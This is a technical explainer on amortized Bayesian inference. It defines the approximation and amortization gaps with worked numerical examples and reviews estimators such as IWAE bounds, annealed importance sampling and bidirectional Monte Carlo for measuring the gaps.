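# The amortization gap and the variational gap in amortized Bayesian inference

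## Posterior inference and the networks that approximate it

Amortized Bayesian inference uses one trained neural network to answer many similar questions about uncertain quantities. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a new calculation for every observation, which is slow for realistic models. The amortized version does most of the computation during training, so the network can then return an approximate answer for a new observation almost at once. That answer can be wrong for two reasons. The network can only return distributions of a chosen form, which may not include the correct one (the approximation gap, or variational gap). It may also fail to return the best distribution of that form (the amortization gap). Both errors matter to anyone who acts on the network's probabilities, and they bear directly on Scientist AI, a proposed AI system that would make predictions rather than pursue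 goals and would use a network to approximate Bayesian probabilities.

### A diagnosis with numbers

Suppose 1% of the people who visit a clinic have a certain disease. A test comes back positive for 90% of those who have it and for 5% of those who don't. If a patient tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

Write x for the observation, here the positive test, and z for whether the patient is ill. Statisticians call z a latent variable: an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain an observation. The 1% is the prior, p(z), the probability of illness before anyone sees the test. The 90% and 5% are the likelihood, p(x|z), the probability of a positive test for each value of z. Multiplying the two gives 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.009 for "ill and positive" and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for "healthy and positive". Their sum, 0.0585, is the marginal likelihood, p(x), the probability that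 the model gives a positive test once the latent variable is summed out. Dividing 0.009 by 0.0585 gives about 15.4%, and that is the posterior probability of illness. In general, Bayes' rule reads

p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x|z).

The top of the fraction is easy to compute for any value of z, since it is the product of two numbers. The bottom can be hard because it sums that product over every possible value of z. With one disease, present or absent, the sum has two terms. With thirty diseases it has about a billion, and with a hundred it has more than 10^30. Some models have a structure that breaks the sum into small pieces, but most rich models don't.

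If z is continuous, the sum becomes an integral. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (Kim, Wiseman and Rush, 2018) distinguishes roughly between a single variable with a modest number of values, which can be enumerated exactly, and a continuous latent vector, which generally can't. *A Frequentist Statistical Introduction to Variational Inference, Autoencoders, and Diffusion Models* (Chen, 2025) gives the standard hard case, in which a neural network turns a vector of Gaussian noise into the mean and variance of an observation such as an image. Averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior would estimate the integral in principle, but so few draws land where the likelihood is high that an enormous number is needed. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves through values of z and visits each about in proportion to its posterior density, becomes prohibitively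 slow at the dimensions that image generation requires.

### Turning inference into a search

Variational inference replaces the intractable sum with an optimization problem. The analyst picks a set of manageable distributions, the variational family, and looks for the member closest to the posterior. A common family is the Gaussians with independent coordinates. With 20 latent variables, each member has 40 parameters, a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate.

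"Closest" needs a definition, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is never negative, it equals zero only when the two distributions match, and it is asymmetric, so it comes in two directions. With q for the approximation and p for the true posterior:

Reverse KL: KL(q||p) = Σ_z q(z) log [q(z) / p(z|x)]

Forward KL: KL(p||q) = Σ_z p(z|x) log [p(z|x) / q(z)]

If a doctor at the clinic puts the chance of illness at 30% instead of the correct 15.4%, the reverse KL is 0.0676 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms) and the forward KL is 0.0577 nats. They differ because the reverse KL averages over the doctor's probabilities and the forward KL over the true ones. The choice between them affects which mistakes a trained network makes.

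Either formula contains the posterior, which is the thing nobody can compute. A short piece of algebra gets round this for the reverse KL. Since p(x) doesn't depend on z, averaging log p(x) over any q changes nothing, and Bayes' rule lets us write p(x) as p(x,z) / p(z|x), where p(x,z) is the product p(z) p(x|z). Writing E_q for an average over values of z drawn from q:

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x,z) − log p(z|x)]

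= E_q[log p(x,z) − log q(z)] + E_q[log q(z) − log p(z|x)]

= ELBO + KL(q||p)

The second line only subtracts log q(z) and adds it back. Its first term is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), where "evidence" is another name for the marginal likelihood. Because the KL term can't be negative, the ELBO never exceeds log p(x), and it equals log p(x) exactly when q is the true posterior.

The identity is useful because the ELBO involves only the prior, the likelihood and q, all of which the analyst can evaluate. For a fixed model log p(x) is a constant, so raising the ELBO lowers the reverse KL by the same amount. At the clinic log p(x) is log 0.0585, or −2.8387. The doctor's 30% gives an ELBO of 0.3 log(0.009/0.3) + 0.7 log(0.0495/0.7), or −2.9063. The difference is the 0.0676 nats already computed. We could check it here because we knew the posterior. In a large model we can compute the ELBO but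 not the difference, so measuring the quality of an approximation takes special methods.

The direct way to use the ELBO is per-instance optimization, which runs a separate search from scratch for each observation. Kim and colleagues describe starting from arbitrary parameters λ for q, then taking K steps uphill along the gradient of the ELBO with respect to λ. Every step needs a backward pass through the whole generative model. Chen points out that the problem is worse while the model itself is still being trained, because each change to the model changes the posterior for every observation. The old values of λ become outdated, and the analyst has to run one optimization inside another.

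### One network for every observation

An inference network is a neural network that takes x as input and outputs λ, the parameters of the approximate posterior. Training adjusts the network's weights to maximize the ELBO summed over the training observations. For a new x, a single forward pass then replaces the K steps of the search.

Amortized inference uses one function in place of a separate optimization for each input. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024), in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*, justify this with a 1973 result by Brown and Purves, which shows that under mild conditions a rule exists that maps every input to its own optimal decision. They illustrate it with the objective log{(3 − X)² + 100(δ − X²)² + 1}, where X is the input and δ the decision. The best δ is always X², so with this rule there is no need to minimize again for each new X. Such a rule also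 has the lowest average loss over all inputs, so it makes sense to look for it by training a network to minimize average loss. The theorem establishes only that the rule exists. A network of limited size, trained on a limited sample, has to approximate it, and can do well on average while doing badly on particular inputs.

The time amortization saves depends on the number of queries. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues report that networks for point estimates (a single best guess instead of a whole posterior) take from a few minutes to a few hours to train, and then typically run at least a hundred times faster than optimization or MCMC. Suppose training takes two hours, each conventional fit takes ten seconds, and each network estimate takes a tenth of a second. The network then saves time overall only after about 730 queries, so a scientist with one dataset would save no time by training it.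 NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2 satellite, by contrast, records about a million light spectra a day, and the conventional estimate of carbon dioxide from each one requires an optimization through a physics model.

### Where the idea and the word came from

Networks of this kind were in use before they were called inference networks. In *The Helmholtz Machine*, Dayan, Hinton and colleagues (1995) faced the same obstacle, since a generative model can usually produce each pattern in exponentially many ways. They dealt with it by maximizing an easily computed lower bound on the probability of the data. The wake-sleep algorithm, a related method from the same year, trained a "recognition model" (now called an inference network) alongside the generative model.

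"Amortized" is an accounting term for writing off an asset's initial cost over time. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) used it in *Learning Stochastic Inverses* for settings where a person or robot must solve many similar inference problems and can shift part of the work to shared precomputation. Their method kept the probabilistic model fixed and learned to run it backwards, from observations to likely causes. An MCMC sampler then used the learned inverses as proposals and could reject bad ones.

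The usual citation for the term is a paper on human reasoning published a year later, *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014). Gershman and Goodman told 146 online participants about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if the superior had defected and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal. The answer to one question, about a middle-ranking officer, was part of the answer to a harder question about the general at the top. When participants saw the easier question first, applying Bayes' rule to their answers predicted their answers to the harder one, with a modest correlation of 0.28. There was no such correlation when the order was reversed. In a second experiment, people answered the harder question faster if they had seen the easier one first. Gershman and Goodman concluded that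 people store and reuse inferences.

An inference network has no stored answer for an image it has never seen, so it generalizes from the images in its training set. In *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014) cited Gershman and Goodman and described their recognition model as a form of amortized inference. They expected generalizing across images to speed up training as well as later queries. They also had to inject noise into the recognition model during training, because without it the model gave inaccurate inferences for unseen data.

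Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, had independently arrived at much the same method, and their name for it, the variational autoencoder (VAE), is the one now used. Both groups needed a way to send gradients through a random draw. For a Gaussian, this can be done by writing z as the mean plus the standard deviation times a separate noise variable, so that the randomness no longer depends on anything the network has to learn. On images of handwritten digits and of faces, the new method converged faster than wake-sleep with the same encoder and reached a higher bound in every experiment. Kingma and Welling noted that wake-sleep optimizes two objectives at once, which together don't amount to a bound on the marginal likelihood, and this may help explain the results. Wake-sleep does have the advantage that it can handle discrete latent variables.

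### Three settings

The same mathematics appears in three settings, and they differ in what is fixed and what is learned.

In a VAE, everything is learned except the form of the prior. A decoder network defines the likelihood p(x|z), an encoder (the inference network) outputs q(z|x), and training adjusts both to raise the same ELBO. The bound can be rearranged as

ELBO = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x)||p(z)).

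The first term rewards codes from which the decoder can reconstruct the input, hence the name "autoencoder". The second keeps those codes close to the prior. The decoder and the prior together define the true posterior, so it changes whenever the decoder does. The ELBO can therefore rise because the model explains the data better, because q moves towards the posterior, or because the posterior moves towards q. Chen notes that the encoder and decoder are in general incompatible, meaning the encoder's distribution isn't the one that Bayes' rule gives for the decoder.

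Scientists more often start with a model they already trust, such as a simulator of an epidemic or of light passing through the atmosphere, and train only the network. The analyst draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from each draw, and trains the network on many pairs of parameters and data to infer the parameters from the data. This works even when the likelihood has no usable formula, as long as the simulator runs. Because the model is fixed, each observation has one correct posterior, even if it is hard to compute, and the network's error is its distance from that posterior.

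In the third setting, the observation is an entire dataset, and the network returns a posterior over the parameters behind all the data points. At the clinic, the input would be every patient's test records, and the output would be a distribution for how common the disease is there. The network has to accept 50 records or 5,000, and their order shouldn't affect the answer. *A Statistical Assessment of Amortized Inference Under Signal-to-Noise Variation and Distribution Shift* (Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) describes two suitable designs. Deep Sets passes each record through the same small network, adds up the results, and feeds the total to a second network. The total is a learned summary statistic. A Transformer compares every record with every other and weights them accordingly. Each training example is a complete dataset, simulated or taken from past analyses, and a new clinic's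 full records count as one query.

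## Splitting the error of an inference network into its parts

When an inference network returns a poor posterior, the analyst can change the variational family or the network. Which change will help depends on where the error comes from. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) gave the standard way to find the source, which is to compare the network's posterior with the best one in its variational family.

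### Two gaps

Take one observation x and a fixed model. Let q be the distribution the network returns, and let q* be the member of the variational family with the highest ELBO for that x. The inference gap is log p(x) − ELBO[q]. Subtracting ELBO[q*] and adding it back splits the gap in two:

log p(x) − ELBO[q] = (log p(x) − ELBO[q*]) + (ELBO[q*] − ELBO[q])

The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortization gap. For any distribution, log p(x) minus its ELBO equals its reverse KL from the true posterior p, so the same equation reads

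KL(q||p) = KL(q*||p) + [KL(q||p) − KL(q*||p)].

Neither part can be negative. The approximation gap is a KL divergence, and the amortization gap can't be negative because the network's answer belongs to the family, so it can't have a lower error than the family's best member. At the clinic, illness has only two values and the doctor may name any probability, so the approximation gap is zero. If we treat the doctor as the network, the whole error of 0.0676 nats is amortization gap.

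The amortization gap is the easier of the two to compute, because log p(x) cancels out of it. It still requires q*, which Cremer and colleagues found by per-instance optimization. They started the mean and variance at the prior's values and followed the gradient until the ELBO stopped improving. Stopping such a search too early overestimates the approximation gap and underestimates the amortization gap.

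Cremer and colleagues made the gaps visible by training a VAE with only two latent variables on handwritten digits and plotting the posteriors for four images. A Gaussian with independent coordinates could fit the first posterior fairly well. The second had correlated coordinates and the third had two peaks, neither of which such a Gaussian can reproduce. For the fourth image, the problem was the encoder, whose output barely overlapped with the true posterior.

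### A worked example

Suppose the true posterior over two latent variables is a Gaussian with means of 0, variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Its contours are ellipses stretched along the diagonal. The variational family consists of all Gaussians with independent coordinates, whose elliptical contours can't tilt.

The best independent Gaussian has the correct means, and each of its variances is 1 divided by the matching diagonal entry of the inverse covariance matrix (Margossian and Blei, 2023, *Amortized Variational Inference*). Here that entry is 1/0.36, so the variance is 0.36, which is also the variance of one coordinate when the other is known (1 − 0.8²). Its standard deviations are therefore 0.6, while the true ones are 1.

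For two Gaussians in two dimensions with the same means, the reverse KL is

KL(q||p) = ½ [tr(Σ⁻¹S) − 2 + ln(det Σ / det S)],

where Σ is the true covariance matrix and S the approximate one. The trace comes to 2 and cancels the −2. The determinants are 0.36 and 0.36², so the KL is −½ ln(1 − 0.64), or 0.51 nats. That is the approximation gap, and no amount of work on the network will reduce it. Letting the family include correlations would remove it entirely, at the price of a fifth parameter.

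Suppose the network gets both variances right but puts one mean at 0.5 instead of 0. This error creates an amortization gap of ½ × 0.5² / 0.36, or 0.35 nats, which raises the inference gap to 0.86 nats.

The amortization gap caused by errors in the means depends on the direction of those errors. If both means are 0.5 too high, the gap is only 0.14 nats, because the errors shift q along the length of the ellipse. If one is 0.5 too high and the other 0.5 too low, q shifts across the ellipse and the gap is 1.25 nats. The network's q is equally far from q* in both cases, but the gap depends on where the true posterior has its mass.

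A small amortization gap doesn't mean that the stated uncertainties are right, either. In this example, a network with zero amortization gap understates each coordinate's standard deviation by 40%. A network that reported the true standard deviation of 1 for each coordinate would have a gap of 0.76 nats, because its distribution would put probability in corners where the true posterior has very little. *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off* (Margossian and Saul, 2023) shows that an independent Gaussian can't match both the individual variances of a correlated target and its entropy, a measure of its overall spread.

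### One term, several meanings

Papers use these names inconsistently. Li, Prague and colleagues (2026), in *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models*, call the approximation gap the "variational gap". *Bounding Evidence and Estimating Log-Likelihood in VAE* (2022) uses the same term for the whole difference between log p(x) and the ELBO. In the Gaussian example, the variational gap is 0.51 nats under the first definition and 0.86 under the second. From here on, "variational gap" means the approximation gap.

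"Amortization gap" varies too. Chen attributes it to the limited expressivity of the network's function, while Zammit-Mangion and colleagues also count incomplete training, for example on too few simulations. Rohleff and Schropp (2026), in *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood*, separate these causes. They study models of how patients respond to drugs, in which each patient has latent parameters of their own and an encoder returns a Gaussian over them. Their inference gap has three parts:

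- the variational family gap, which is the approximation gap under another name;
- the amortization gap in a narrow sense, meaning what the encoder would still lose with the best weights it could have;
- the optimization gap, meaning the further loss because training hasn't reached those weights.

The last two add up to what Cremer and colleagues call the amortization gap. Below, "amortization gap" has that broader meaning, and "optimization gap" refers to the part due to training.

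An extension of the Gaussian example shows the difference. Suppose there are three equally common inputs, −1, 0 and 1, and the best value for the first mean is the square of the input: 1, 0 and 1. Everything else about the posterior stays the same. The encoder is linear, so its output for this mean must be a straight line in the input. The best such line is flat at 2/3, which adds an average of 0.31 nats to the error. If training stops with a flat line at 0.5, every output is off by 0.5 and the average added error is 0.35 nats. The optimization gap is the difference, about 0.04 nats. Further training could remove only that much, and removing the other 0.31 nats would require a nonlinear encoder.

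At input 0, though, the half-trained line is closer to the right answer than the best line is. The optimization gap can therefore be negative for a single input, so splitting the amortization gap into parts makes sense only for a total or an average over inputs. Cremer and colleagues define their gaps for each observation separately.

In practice it's hard to tell the two causes apart. Margossian and Blei suggest informally checking whether the ELBO rises after a few steps of per-instance optimization, once the network has converged. If it does, the network may be too simple, or its training may have got stuck at a local optimum. If it doesn't, there may still be a problem, because the ELBO can take many steps to improve in high dimensions.

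When the analyst is also fitting the model, encoder errors carry over into the estimates of the model's parameters. Rohleff and Schropp measure the distance δ between the encoder's outputs and the best ones. Under their assumptions, if δ stays small, the distance between the estimated population parameters and a well-behaved maximum of the ELBO ends up at most a constant times δ. The amortization gap, which is the resulting loss in ELBO, grows with the square of δ, so cutting the gap to a quarter only halves the bound on the parameter error. The usual practice of training the encoder for a fixed number of steps per round doesn't shrink δ to zero.

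### When a single function can give every best answer

*Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) states that if a mapping from observations to their best posterior parameters exists, a sufficiently large and deep network should in theory be able to learn it. Only the optimization gap would then remain. Margossian and Blei asked when such a mapping exists.

Their setting is one dataset with observations x₁ to x_N. Each observation x_n has its own latent variable z_n, and all of them may share unknown parameters θ. Per-instance optimization gives each z_n its own best parameters, written ν_n*. An inference network f receives x_n alone, so to match the per-instance result it must satisfy

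f(x_n) = ν_n* for every n.

This is impossible for a network of any size if two equal observations need different answers, because a function must return the same output for the same input.

Margossian and Blei prove that a suitable function always exists for what they call simple hierarchical models, which have the form

p(θ, z, x) = p(θ) Π_n p(z_n|θ) p(x_n|z_n, θ).

Here each latent variable depends only on the shared parameters, and each observation depends only on those parameters and its own latent variable. The standard VAE has this structure, and so does the clinic when the prevalence of the disease, θ, is unknown. In the clinic, z_n is whether patient n is ill, and x_n is that patient's test result.

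The proof rests on a known property of the best factorized approximation:

q*(z_n) ∝ exp{ E_q*(θ) [log p(z_n|θ) + log p(x_n|z_n, θ)] }

Other patients' results affect the diagnosis of patient n because they change what the clinic believes about prevalence. They affect it only through q*(θ), which is the same for every patient. Two patients with the same test result therefore get the same diagnosis, so one function can map any patient's test result to a diagnosis. That function is specific to the dataset, because a different set of patients would lead to a different q*(θ) and, in general, a different function.

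In one of their examples, the inference function is a straight line. The model is x_n = θ + τz_n + noise, with a standard normal prior on z_n, a flat prior on θ and a noise variance of σ². The best mean for z_n is τ/(σ² + τ²) times the difference between x_n and the average observation, and the best variance is the same for every n. The inference function therefore needs only an intercept, a slope and a variance, however many observations there are. On 10,000 simulated observations, it reached the same ELBO as 10,000 separate fits in about a tenth of the time.

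The theorem also has a converse. Among the models that Margossian and Blei consider, any other pattern of dependence allows some choice of distributions for which no such function exists. Such a function can still exist in symmetric special cases, for instance when every latent variable has the same best approximation.

Training may fail to find a good function even when one exists. In a nonlinear version of the same example, a network with two hidden layers of only four units each could match the separate fits, yet some training runs hadn't converged after 20,000 iterations. All of the loss in those runs was optimization gap. Li and colleagues argue that the amortization gap is negligible in their patient models because the models are simple hierarchical ones and the encoder approximates the ideal function. The theorem supports the first reason, but whether the encoder approximates the ideal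 function is an empirical question, since they deliberately keep it small (fewer than 32 hidden units per layer) to avoid overfitting.

### Time series

Sequence models often violate the condition, but changing the network's input sometimes fixes the problem. In what Margossian and Blei call a saw time series, each latent variable z_n depends on the previous observation x_{n−1} and generates x_n. A network that receives only x_n gives the same output whenever x_n is the same, even though the best output also depends on x_{n−1}. They simulated 1,000 observations and found that such a network fell short of the per-instance optimum even with hidden layers of 20 units. A network that received both x_{n−1} and x_n reached the optimum with four units per layer.

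The amortization gap is harder to close in a hidden Markov model, where each latent state depends on the previous one. For example, a vehicle drifts along a road while an instrument records its position with some noise. Every measurement provides information about every position, and the most about the nearest ones. Margossian and Blei conclude that for some hidden Markov models, no function of only part of the sequence can return the best approximation for every latent state.

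Their numerical example doesn't prove the point because it makes every observation equal, which in their model makes the best means equal too. The same model proves the point with other data. Let each position equal the previous one plus noise of variance 1, and each measurement equal the position plus noise of variance 1. Far from the ends of the sequence, the best mean for a position gives a measurement k steps away a weight of about 0.447 × 0.382^k. Now suppose every measurement is 0 except for a single 10, and the network receives a measurement and its two neighbors. The network's input is three zeros both two steps and ten steps from the 10, but the best mean is 0.65 at two steps and almost exactly 0 at ten, so no network can return the best mean at both positions.

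In this model, a window of five measurements on either side excludes data that carry less than 0.5% of the total weight, so the gap is tiny, though it never closes completely. A model in which distant observations matter more would need a wider window.

### Leaving out the future

Many sequence models use an inference network that receives no later observations. This suits a robot or a forecasting system, which has to estimate the current state before the next observations arrive. But the ELBO compares the network's output with the posterior given the whole sequence. In *Mind the Gap When Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models*, Bayer, Soelch and colleagues (2021) work out how this mismatch affects training. They list several well-known designs with the problem, including PlaNet and SLAC, two systems that learn to make decisions from a stream of observations.

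Suppose the same past can lead to several futures, each with its own full posterior. The network has to return one distribution for all of them. A sensible answer would be their average, a mixture that covers every possibility. Minimizing the expected reverse KL gives something else:

log q(z) = E[log p(z | past, future)] + constant,

where the expectation runs over futures. Averaging the logarithms amounts to multiplying the posteriors together, so a value of z that is very improbable under any one future gets a very low probability overall. Take two equally likely futures, with posteriors centered at −2 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5. The mixture has two peaks. The distribution that training favors has a single peak at 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, four standard deviations from either of the centers.

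In the paper's smallest example, the network does not see the observation x. The latent variable z has a standard normal prior, and x equals √0.9 times z plus noise of variance 0.1. Without x, the correct answer is the prior, which has a standard deviation of 1. But under the ELBO, the standard deviation of the best single distribution to use for every x works out to only 0.32. Its average reverse KL is 4.5 nats, compared with 7.85 for the prior, so training would push a network away from the correct answer and towards an overconfident one.

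Bayer and colleagues call this loss the conditioning gap and treat it as a third source of error, since a richer family or a larger network wouldn't reduce it. Cremer and colleagues' formula measures the amortization gap against the best fit for the full sequence, so that gap includes the loss. In the example, the family contains every true posterior, so all 4.5 nats are part of the amortization gap under that formula.

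The conditioning gap vanishes when the missing observations would add no information beyond what the network already has. This happens if the state evolves deterministically, or if the current observation fully reveals it. Some earlier studies found almost no benefit from giving the network the whole sequence, and Bayer and colleagues conjecture that those studies mostly used datasets that meet one of these conditions. In their own experiments on traffic flow, handwritten digits and drone flights, full sequences improved the results.

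### Information lost inside the network

Networks that accept datasets of any size usually compress them into a fixed-length summary, often by averaging, which can discard information needed for inference. Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, analyzes a network that uses measurements of an unknown curve at several locations to predict its value elsewhere. In the simplified version he studies, the variational family contains the exact posterior of the network's latent variable, so the approximation gap is zero.

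He gives a case with two measurements and a single averaged feature. Locations 0.10 and 0.90 produce an average of 0, and so do 0.45 and 0.55. The close pair is much less informative, with a true posterior variance of 0.94 compared with 0.30 for the widely spaced pair. Because the averages are equal, the network must output the same variance for both. Averaging products of the features instead of the features themselves fixes this. With three features and 500 measurements, it cut the amortization gap from 0.0014 nats to 0.000028 nats.

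If the network learns its own summary, training can also cause information loss. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) calls the failure to learn a maximally informative summary the "representation gap", and lists limited capacity, too few simulations and poor training among its causes. The part of the network that computes the summary improves only through the training signal from the part that uses it. The second part tends not to use information that it can't yet exploit, so the summary can end up missing useful information even when the network has enough capacity to include it.

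## How the distance to the true posterior is measured

Measuring an inference gap requires log p(x), which is intractable in most models. Most methods therefore bound log p(x) from below and, where possible, from above. Another method combines two averages so that log p(x) cancels.

### Averaging weighted draws

Each value of z drawn from the network's distribution q has an importance weight, w = p(z,x) / q(z|x). The average weight approaches p(x) as the number of draws grows. At the clinic, the doctor who puts the chance of illness at 30% gives "ill" a weight of 0.009/0.3 = 0.03 and "healthy" a weight of 0.0495/0.7 = 0.0707. Averaging these using the doctor's probabilities gives 0.0585, the correct marginal likelihood. The ELBO is the average of log w, and an average of logarithms can't exceed the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the ELBO is at most log p(x).

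Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, reduced the shortfall by averaging k weights before taking the logarithm:

L_k = E[ log ( (w₁ + … + w_k) / k ) ], with each z_i drawn independently from q.

L_k is usually called the IWAE bound, and with k = 1 it is the ELBO. They proved that L_k never falls as k rises, and that it converges to log p(x) if the weights are bounded. They introduced it as a training objective, but it also works as an estimator for a trained network. The doctor's ELBO is 0.068 nats below log p(x), while the IWAE bound is 0.030 nats below with two draws and about 0.005 nats below with ten.

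*Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* (Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud, 2017) showed that the IWAE bound, L_k, is the ordinary ELBO of a different, more complex distribution, which is implied by reweighting the network's samples. The bound can therefore be tight even when the network's own approximation to the posterior is poor. To estimate the network's own inference gap, the analyst subtracts its ELBO from L_k. This tends to underestimate the gap, because L_k is itself below log p(x).

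The estimated gap can be much too small if q misses part of the posterior. Suppose the posterior has two equal peaks, at −5 and 5, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the network returns only the left one. Practically every draw then has the same weight, p(x)/2, which looks like a sign that q fits well. The ELBO and the IWAE bound coincide, so the estimated gap is zero, but the true gap is log 2, or 0.69 nats. In theory the gap would eventually show up in L_k, but only after more than 10^18 draws.

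### Annealed importance sampling

Drawing z from the prior avoids depending on the network, but usually takes far too many draws. Annealed importance sampling (AIS), which Radford Neal published in 2001, replaces the single leap from prior to posterior with many small steps. It uses a series of intermediate distributions proportional to

f_t(z) = p(z) p(x|z)^β_t,

where β_t rises from 0, which gives the prior, to 1, which gives the posterior. One run, or chain, goes as follows:

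1. Draw z from the prior and set the weight w to 1.
2. Raise β a little, from β_{t−1} to β_t, and multiply w by p(x|z) to the power β_t − β_{t−1}.
3. Move z with an MCMC step designed for the new distribution.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until β reaches 1.

The average of the final weights over many chains is an unbiased estimate of p(x), even if the MCMC steps are too few for z to settle into each new distribution. The proof compares two ways of producing a whole path of z values. The forward procedure is the one described above, and the reverse procedure starts from an exact posterior sample and makes the same kinds of moves in the opposite order. Because the moves are reversible, most factors cancel, and the path's probability under the reverse procedure divided by its probability under the forward one is w/p(x). This ratio averages to 1 over forward paths, so w averages to p(x).

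The logarithm of the estimate is a lower bound on log p(x) in two senses. Its average is at most log p(x), again by Jensen's inequality. It also rarely exceeds log p(x) by much, because a non-negative quantity seldom exceeds its average by a large factor (Markov's inequality). The probability that it exceeds log p(x) by b nats or more is at most e^−b, which is 5% for 3 nats and 0.7% for 5.

Nothing similar limits how far the estimate can undershoot. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, warn that an unbiased estimator can be drastically too low almost every time, with rare, enormous values raising its average to the true value. Using more intermediate distributions brings the AIS estimate closer to the true value, but the lower bound alone doesn't show how many are enough.

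### An upper bound from simulated data

Good upper bounds are harder to find. Grosse and colleagues explain that a lower bound only requires locating regions where the posterior has a lot of mass, whereas an upper bound requires ruling out any further mass elsewhere. Their method, bidirectional Monte Carlo (BDMC), avoids this problem by using simulated observations.

When z is drawn from the prior and x from p(x|z), the pair has the same distribution as if x had been drawn first, from p(x), and z second, from the posterior p(z|x). So z is an exact sample from the posterior for that x. One such sample is enough to start AIS at the posterior and run it backwards to the prior. The backward weights have expected value 1/p(x), so minus the logarithm of their sample average is, in expectation, an upper bound on log p(x), and it rarely falls far below log p(x).

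In the clinic example, the two bounds approach the true value of −2.839 for a positive test. The average bounds from a single chain are given below, assuming that each MCMC step draws a fresh value from the current distribution and that β rises in equal steps.

| Steps from prior to posterior | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.967 | −2.551 |
| 2 | −2.922 | −2.714 |
| 10 | −2.859 | −2.817 |
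| 100 | −2.841 | −2.837 |

In realistic models the MCMC moves are far from perfect, so chains need many more steps. Grosse and colleagues simulated datasets of 50 points in 25 dimensions from three models and ran chains in both directions until the bounds agreed to within 1 nat. They treated the result as the truth and scored other methods against it.

One of those methods was variational inference with per-instance optimization. On the clustering model, a run took 0.1 seconds, but the best ELBO after many restarts was 15 nats too low. Starting the search from the latent values that had generated the data didn't help, so the shortfall was probably an approximation gap rather than the result of the search getting stuck. AIS took 38 seconds to reduce its typical error to 7 nats.

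### The sampler's error and the network's error

The distance between the two bounds also limits how far the samples at the end of the forward AIS chain are from the posterior. Grosse, Ancha and Roy (2016), in *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo*, proved this as follows. Let a be the distribution of those samples and p the true posterior. Then, on average,

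lower bound ≤ log p(x) − KL(a||p)

upper bound ≥ log p(x) + KL(p||a).

The lower bound falls short by exactly the KL divergence between whole forward paths and whole reverse paths. Ignoring everything except the last value can't increase a KL divergence, so the shortfall is at least KL(a||p). The same argument in the other direction shows that the upper bound is too high by at least KL(p||a). The distance between the bounds is therefore at least KL(a||p) + KL(p||a), which is the symmetrized KL divergence, or Jeffreys divergence.

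Whole paths contain much more than their last values, so the upper bound could have been too loose to be useful. It was tested on distributions over a 7 × 7 grid, which are small enough for exact calculation. In two hard cases, where the sampler struggled to move between separate peaks, the symmetrized KL was 1.84 and 1.09 nats, and the bounds were 2.31 and 1.18. In an easy case, the true value was 0.005 and the bound was 0.07, which is more than ten times too high but still low enough to show that the sampler was working.

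These bounds measure the accuracy of the AIS sampler, not of the inference network. If the chains start from the prior, they don't use the network, so the bounds can be tight even when the network is bad. To evaluate the network, the analyst has to subtract its ELBO from each bound, which gives a range for the inference gap. With the ten-step bounds above, the doctor's inference gap is between 0.048 and 0.089 nats, and the true value is 0.068.

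In their study of VAEs, Cremer and colleagues ran 100 AIS chains per image, each with 10,000 intermediate distributions. They started the chains from the prior so that the estimate wouldn't depend on the encoder. They also computed the IWAE bound from 5,000 draws and used the higher of the two bounds. On simulated images, the forward and backward BDMC estimates were within 0.1 nats of each other for models of handwritten digits and of clothing, and within 1 nat for a model of small photographs. Any remaining underestimate of log p(x) makes the approximation gap look smaller than it is but doesn't change the amortization gap.

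Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016), in *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, found that starting AIS from the encoder's output instead of the prior made it fast enough to run repeatedly during training. However, a chain that starts there may never reach a peak that the encoder has missed. Wu and colleagues also compared AIS with estimators that need less computation. The IWAE bound was reasonably accurate but sometimes misleading. A common estimator based on smoothing the model's samples gave similar scores to three types of image model, although AIS showed that VAEs were several hundred nats ahead of the other two.

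### Checking the network directly

With simulated pairs, the analyst can measure a network's error without running any chains. Domke (2021), in *An Easy to Interpret Diagnostic for Approximate Inference*, derived the check from a simple cancellation. For each simulated pair (z, x), run the network on x, draw a second value z̃ from its answer, and compute

d = [log p(z,x) − log q(z|x)] − [log p(z̃,x) − log q(z̃|x)].

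Because z is an exact posterior sample, the first bracket averages to log p(x) + KL(p||q). The second averages to the ELBO, which is log p(x) − KL(q||p). Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log p(x), so d averages to the network's symmetrized KL. For a positive test at the clinic, the first bracket averages −2.7810 and the second −2.9063. The difference, 0.1253 nats, is the sum of the doctor's forward KL (0.0577) and reverse KL (0.0676).

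The check needs a model that the analyst can both simulate and evaluate, and a network that returns a density as well as samples. It gives a single number for the joint posterior, with a confidence interval, whereas many calibration tests examine one coordinate at a time. Domke lists the computation needed to repeat inference on every simulated dataset as a drawback, but an amortized network avoids most of it.

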